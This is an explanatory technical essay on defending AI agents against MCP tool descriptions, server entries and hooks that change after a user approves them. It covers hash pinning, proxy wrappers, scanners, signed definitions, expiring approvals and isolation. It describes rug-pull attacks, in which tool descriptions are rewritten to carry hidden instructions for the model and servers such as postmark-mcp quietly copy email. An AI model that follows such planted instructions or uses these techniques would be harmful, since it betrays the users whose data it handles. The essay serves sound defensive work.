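The first two measures, keeping a record and checking again, depend on each other. A hash gives no protection unless a program compares it with the current content, which is why the plugin pins that some coding agents did not enforce were ineffective. A second check is only as reliable as the record it uses. Cursor combined the two measures when it began asking users for approval again after any edit to a server's entry.

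### Pinning a tool definition

Suppose a weather server offers a tool called get_forecast, which takes the name of a city and returns tomorrow's weather. A client that pins tool definitions would handle it as follows. (The hashes here are invented and shortened. Real ones made with SHA-256, a common method, are usually written as 64 characters.)

1. The client puts the definition into a standard form. A server can send the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, which would change the hash but not the meaning. So the client sorts the fields alphabetically and removes optional spaces. In simplified form, the result is:

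   ```
   {"description":"Returns tomorrow's weather for a city.","inputs":{"city":"text"},"name":"get_forecast"}
   ```

2. It computes the hash of this text, which is 7c1e09ab.
3. It shows the user the full definition. If the user approves, the client stores the hash and the approved text under the names of the server and the tool.
4. Whenever it gets the server's list of tools, it repeats the first two steps and compares the new hash with the stored one. If they match, it passes the definition to the model.
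5. If they differ, it keeps the definition from the model and asks the user.

In symbols, let d be the definition the server has just sent, c(d) its standard form, H the hash function and h the stored hash. The client accepts the tool only if

H(c(d)) = h.

Suppose the server's developer adds "in Celsius" to the description. Even a tiny edit changes the whole hash, so the new one, d402b6f8, looks nothing like the old one. The client can use the hashes to detect that the description changed, but it needs the approved text from step 3 to show the user that only "in Celsius" was added.

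trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a security blog post, recommends nearly the same procedure, with a separate hash for each tool. Servers can send a long list in several pages, and a single hash of each raw reply could change when only the paging had.

The method in the post hashes only the tool's name, description and input format, which leaves out annotations such as a note that the tool only reads data. If a client skips confirmation for read-only tools, the user would want to know when a tool gains that note. Hashing the whole definition takes no more effort and would detect the change.

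Pinning preserves whatever the user accepted first, including a mistake. MCP Hangar is a gateway through which an organisation can route its agents' MCP traffic. Its design decision record *ADR-004* (2026) rejects automatically pinning every tool on first sight as a security risk, and instead requires an administrator to approve each new hash.

### Tools that do the comparing

Trail of Bits, a security company, built a wrapper that adds pinning to any agent that uses MCP. It is called mcp-context-protector, and it sits between the agent and a server and relays their messages. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes how it handles a server:

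1. When the user adds a server, the wrapper blocks all of its features and does not even pass the tool descriptions to the agent.
2. The user opens a separate command-line program and reviews the server's general instructions, its tool descriptions and the descriptions of each tool's inputs.
3. If the user approves, the wrapper saves all of this in a local database and makes the tools available.
4. If a tool is later new or different, the wrapper withholds that tool and leaves the others available. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

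Trail of Bits calls this trust on first use, but it is stricter than the term usually implies because the user must also review the first version. The wrapper withholds unapproved tool descriptions from the model, since they can influence the model even if it never calls the tool.

Invariant's scanner, MCP-Scan, also hashes tool definitions to detect changes. According to Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan*, its scan mode is a static check that runs only when the user starts it, while its proxy mode continuously monitors MCP traffic in the background.

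The scan mode also leaves a gap. Invariant Labs explained at the launch that the scanner connects to each server and retrieves the descriptions itself, while the agent fetches its own copy at a different time. A clean scan on Monday therefore doesn't show that the descriptions the agent fetches later are safe. Trail of Bits makes a similar criticism, that a scan of the first installed version would miss an attack that arrives in an update. It considers the proxy mode comparable to its own wrapper, except that the user has to start the proxy as a separate process. Vazquez-Elsayed (2026), in *MCP Security Scanning*, reports that the security company Snyk now maintains the scanner under the name Snyk Agent Scan.

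Where the comparison runs also determines which servers it covers. According to trackr.live, common clients do not log the descriptions they receive, so a company's security team has nothing to compare unless it routes the traffic through a gateway. A gateway doesn't cover servers that run on a developer's own laptop. The Trail of Bits wrapper works with local servers too, but somebody has to set it up on every laptop.

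A third tool, Herkos, compares only tool descriptions with an earlier snapshot. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval* explains that the tool would not have caught MCPoison, because that flaw involved the command that starts a server, which Herkos never reads. The page recommends the Trail of Bits wrapper for that purpose, but the wrapper may not catch a changed command in time. Trail of Bits describes checking the text that a server sends, and a local server has to be running before it can send anything, so the changed command would presumably have run before the wrapper compared the descriptions. An agent needs a separate check on the entry that contains the command, like the one Cursor added.

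None of these comparisons covers a server's code. The postmark-mcp package could start copying people's email without changing its tool descriptions. The Trail of Bits wrapper has an option to pass each tool's results through a guardrail, a separate program that looks for hidden instructions, and quarantine suspicious results until the user releases them. That could stop some malicious results from reaching the model, but it would not reveal the copying.

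### Hooks and the scripts they call

According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has also hashed the exact definition of each hook and skipped any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up.

OpenAI's *Hooks* documentation says the rule covers hooks that come with plugins, so installing a plugin does not approve its hooks. If an update adds a hook to a plugin, Codex will not run the hook until the user has reviewed it. There are two exceptions. Hooks that an organisation's administrators install centrally run without review, and users can't turn them off. An engineer can also skip the review for a single automated run, an option OpenAI intends for builds that vet their hooks in some other way.

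Skipping a changed hook is safe when the hook might be malicious, but some hooks are themselves safeguards. OpenAI suggests using a hook to stop people from pasting secret keys into a prompt. If a colleague corrects a typo in that hook's definition, Codex skips it for each user until they review the new version, and nothing checks their prompts for keys in the meantime. Organisations can avoid this by installing such hooks centrally.

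The larger gap is that a hook's definition usually just names a script to run, as most of OpenAI's examples do. Datadog notes that the hash does not cover the script's contents. Suppose the Monday programmer has approved a Codex hook that runs a script in the project. If her colleagues edit the script but not the definition, the hash still matches on Wednesday and Codex runs the edited script.

OpenAI could extend the hash to the script, but scripts call other programs and load libraries, which can also change. Hashing every dependency would mean hashing most of the machine. It might be sensible to stop at the files inside the project, because a colleague or a stranger can change those with an ordinary commit. The user would then see a prompt after each edit to a script that a hook calls, and such edits are probably rare in many projects.

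### Signed definitions

A pin shows that something has changed but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), a 2025 proposal, would add that information to MCP. Each provider would give every tool definition a version number and sign it with a private key. Clients could then look up the matching public key and use it to confirm that the provider signed the definition and that it has not changed since.

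A client that follows the proposal would check a definition in this order:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks.
3. If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same, it compares hashes. A difference suggests tampering, so the client logs a warning and asks again.
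5. If the version number is lower, it follows a local policy, which may be to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.

Signing tool definitions would help against impostors. A client that had Postmark's public key could tell that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark. But a signature only establishes whose key signed the definition. Signing would therefore do little against a provider who turns malicious or someone who steals the provider's key, because the harmful version would carry a valid signature.

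The proposal also tries to cover the code behind a tool. A definition may include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the replies it gives. If the contract changes, so does the definition, and the user has to approve it again.

This falls short in the paper's own example. A tool called Daily Wallpaper sets a new background picture each day. Weeks after the user approved it, its provider changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds, but leaves the version number at 1.0. The new code could work without any new kind of request or reply, so the contract and its hash could stay the same. The permissions in the signed definition might stop it, but only if something on the user's machine enforces them. A program that runs with the user's full access can read the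 documents whatever its definition declares.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has not adopted ETDI or anything like it. As of 28 November 2026, its list of accepted and final proposals had no entry for signing tool definitions or pinning them by hash. A less ambitious proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar, whose developers decided to implement it anyway and saw a commercial advantage in being first. A published hash would help a client only if the client also computed the hash itself, since a dishonest server could keep publishing the old hash after changing a tool.

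Developers can try ETDI with the *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, which is available on PyPI but isn't part of the official protocol. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, has sections on signing tool definitions and detecting rug pulls. Anyone can submit a draft, so the submission doesn't indicate IETF support.

Progress has been slow because ETDI needs providers to manage signing keys and client developers to verify signatures, and neither group gains much until the other has done its part. The proposal lists this among its difficulties, along with slower tool calls and the problem of explaining permissions to users. Trail of Bits spoke well of ETDI but built a wrapper that needs no changes to the server or the agent.

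### Checking many times in a row

If one check leaves a gap, a designer might try checking repeatedly. Unix engineers tested this idea on the file race, in which a privileged program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it.

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, first proved that no sequence of such checks is safe against an attacker who can win every race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and the protected file in place before every other operation, so the program never detects an inconsistency. But real attackers lose most races, and Dean and Hu wanted to exploit this.

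Their program checks and opens the file once, then repeats both operations k more times. After each repetition, it confirms that it has opened the same file as before. With k = 1 the sequence is check, open, check, open. Every check has to find the permitted file and every opening has to reach the protected one, so the attacker must make a switch in each of the three gaps. In general there are 2k + 2 operations with 2k + 1 gaps between them. If the attacker wins each race with probability p, and the races are independent, the attack succeeds with probability of about

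p^(2k+1).

The program's work grows in proportion to k, while the attacker's chance shrinks exponentially. Dean and Hu measured p on several machines. On one with a single processor, the attack on the unprotected program worked 14 times in a million attempts, and on one with two processors it worked 117,573 times in a million. They took 0.1 as a rough upper limit and suggested k = 7, which gives

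0.1^15 = 10^(−15).

The million attempts on the single-processor machine took about 13 hours. At that speed, an attacker would need about 1.5 million years to make 10^15 attempts.

In their tests, they never saw an attack succeed under normal conditions with even one extra round, so they slowed the program down to make the races easy to win and added random delays. Out of 100,000 attempts on Linux, the attacker succeeded 99,992 times with no extra rounds, 43,479 times with one and 550 times with five. The attacker's chance of success fell with each extra round, much as the formula predicted.

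A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the scheme in a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. With k = 7, their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and 100 of 100 on Solaris.

The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. If the fifteen races had been equally hard and independent, a success rate of 92% would mean that the attacker won each one with probability

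0.92^(1/15) ≈ 0.994,

where Dean and Hu had expected 0.1 at most. More rounds would hardly have helped. At 0.994 per race, an attacker would still win all 201 races of a program with k = 100 about a third of the time. Borisov and colleagues did attack a randomised version with k = 100, and won between 19% and 88% of the trials, depending on the system.

Dean and Hu had written that independence was "obviously not realistic", but they expected moderate departures from it to make little difference. They thought the real danger was an attacker who could synchronise exactly with the program, which their random delays were meant to prevent. But all the races ran on the same machine, under conditions the attacker could influence, so someone who found a reliable way to win one race could use it on the next fourteen. The low odds in the first paper were for the attacks Dean and Hu had tried, and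 a better attack raised the odds in every race.

The same caution applies to repeated checks in agents. A client that compares tool definitions every hour instead of every day will notice an accidental change sooner, but it gains much less against a server that can detect when a check is running. Even when an agent validates a web page just before clicking, the low odds of an attack depend partly on the page being unable to detect when the check ends.

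### Using the copy that passed the check

Borisov and colleagues recommend that privileged programs drop the separate permission check before opening a file. Instead, the program starts a helper that has only the user's rights, and the helper tries to open the file. If the user is not allowed to open it, the operating system refuses. Otherwise, the helper passes the open file back to the main program as a file descriptor. The operating system checks permission as it opens the file, so the program doesn't rely on an earlier result that could be out of date.

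On Linux, the helper method took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for Dean and Hu's scheme at k = 7 and 3 for the original unsafe pair of operations. But it was faster than the scheme at k = 100, which took 393 microseconds and was still insecure. Both research teams also favoured a new operating system option that would open a file using the user's rights directly.

Jiang and colleagues describe two habits behind such fixes: getting hold of the object itself early instead of looking it up again by name, and combining the check with the use wherever the system allows.

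An agent that reads text can often check and use the same copy easily. Once a client has received a tool definition, nobody outside, including the server, can alter the copy in its memory, so the client can hash that copy and pass it to the model. The Trail of Bits wrapper works this way because it relays the messages it has checked, whereas a scanner that fetches a separate copy doesn't check the one the model receives.

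In sessions under the July 2026 revision of MCP, the official Python client reuses its cached copy of a server's tool list for as long as the server permits, without contacting the server again, according to Model Context Protocol. A comparison "on each listing" may therefore check the same cached text several times. This is harmless because the model receives that same text.

For a hook, Codex would have to check the script and then run exactly the contents it checked, which is harder when an ordinary program opens the script by name. The agent has no copy of a remote server's code or a seller's price, so only the party that controls the code or price can ensure that the agent uses the version it checked.

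### Approvals that expire

The other remedies address changes in the trusted item itself. Expiry also covers cases where the item is unchanged but the reasons for trusting it no longer hold, such as when a contractor leaves or someone discovers a vulnerability in a pinned version.

It is a blunt instrument, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose each approval lasts T days and something relevant changes at a random time during that period. The outdated approval then stays in force for T/2 days on average and T days at worst. A user with n approvals has to renew about

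30n / T

of them each month. With ten approvals, a limit of 90 days means about three renewals a month, but an outdated approval may last for three months. A limit of seven days reduces that to a week and brings about 43 renewals a month, nearly all of them for things that have not changed. The user also learns nothing new from such a prompt, because it appears on schedule and not in response to anything.

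The time limits that MCP servers now attach to their tool lists apply to the client's copy of the list, so they don't make the user's approval expire. In McCaffrey's design, the client may even keep using an old list if the server is unreachable. The client would have to set any limit on the approval, since a malicious server would choose one that never expired.

Expiry probably makes most sense for approvals that are both broad and easy to forget, such as permission for a build script to make an agent skip the folder-trust check. An administrator could grant that exception for a month and then have to decide again. For saved memories, looking up the facts again worked better than a timer, but an agent cannot look up an administrator's judgement about who may change a project.

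### When ordinary updates look like attacks

A tool description's hash changes whether an edit corrects a typo or adds a malicious instruction. In an example from trackr.live, a developer updates an MCP server as normal and gets three alerts because the maintainer has reworded three tool descriptions. People building a server edit its descriptions throughout the day.

The number of prompts depends mostly on the few servers that change often. In an illustrative calculation with assumed inputs, a developer uses ten servers. Eight change their tool definitions once a year, two change them four times a month, and each change affects three tools.

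| | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from the eight quiet servers | 8 × 1/12 | 0.7 |
| Changes from the two busy servers | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| Prompts, if the client groups the tools in each change | 0.7 + 8 | about 9 |
| Prompts, if the client asks about each tool separately | 8.7 × 3 | 26 |

At 26 prompts a month, the developer answers 312 a year. Even if one of them concerned a malicious change, which would be very bad luck, 311 would be harmless. After approving a hundred in a row without incident, the developer would have little reason to read the next one closely. Removing the two busy servers would leave about two prompts a month.

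Trail of Bits warns that users who see too many alerts will miss signs of malicious behaviour or stop using such tools. trackr.live says that alerts from servers under development are the most common reason teams switch off this kind of detection in the second month. Both warnings are plausible, but neither comes with figures on how often people approve changes or how long they spend reading them. *ETDI* cites studies of Android permissions as evidence that clear, low-friction requests lead to safer decisions. But a request that an app makes once is rather different from the twenty-sixth prompt of the month.

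The Trail of Bits wrapper makes careless approval somewhat harder, because the user has to open another program instead of pressing a key. That inconvenience could also lead people to remove the wrapper, particularly if a tool disappears during a task.

When servers change often, Trail of Bits recommends that an organisation's security engineers review the changes centrally. If 200 developers all used the ten servers in the example, together they would answer 5,200 prompts a month, whereas a central team would have about nine changes to review and could read each one properly. But developers would have to wait for the team's decision, and one mistaken approval would affect all 200 of them.

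trackr.live suggests sorting the changes by version number. If the server's version has gone up, the change goes into a queue for routine approval. If the description has changed and the version has not, someone should investigate at once. This is a useful way to find careless tampering, but the harmful release of postmark-mcp had a new version number like any other release, so a reviewer can't treat the routine queue as the safe one.

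A client can reduce the number of prompts without guessing which changes are harmless. It can group all the changes in a release into one prompt that shows only the words that differ, and it can leave a changed tool switched off until the user needs it. Some changes would then never lead to a prompt, because the user never calls the tool again.

### Isolation when a check is out of date

Some changes will get past every check because no record covers them or a tired user approves them. Isolation limits what the changed code can reach.

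Datadog advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials. This could be a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the developer can delete afterwards. If a hook's script has changed since the developer approved the hook, it still runs, but there are no passwords or other projects there for it to read. Deleting the machine also removes any hooks or settings the script left behind. This works even if the developer didn't notice the change.

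trackr.live recommends giving each tool that needs credentials as little access as possible. This limits the damage if a user mistakenly trusts a compromised server. If the server's key can only read one code repository, the attacker can read only that repository, whereas a key to the company's whole cloud account would give the attacker access to the entire account.

Isolation can't remove the access that a tool needs for its work. An email server has to handle the user's messages, and postmark-mcp did its damage using only that access. Running it in a virtual machine would have protected the user's files but not their mail.

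A disposable environment is also less practical for a developer's main project, where the agent may need keys to test or publish the software. One option is to have the agent prepare a release inside the environment and a person publish it from outside, so that the publishing key never enters the environment. That person still has to review the files before using them, because the files are moving from an isolated machine to one that holds credentials.
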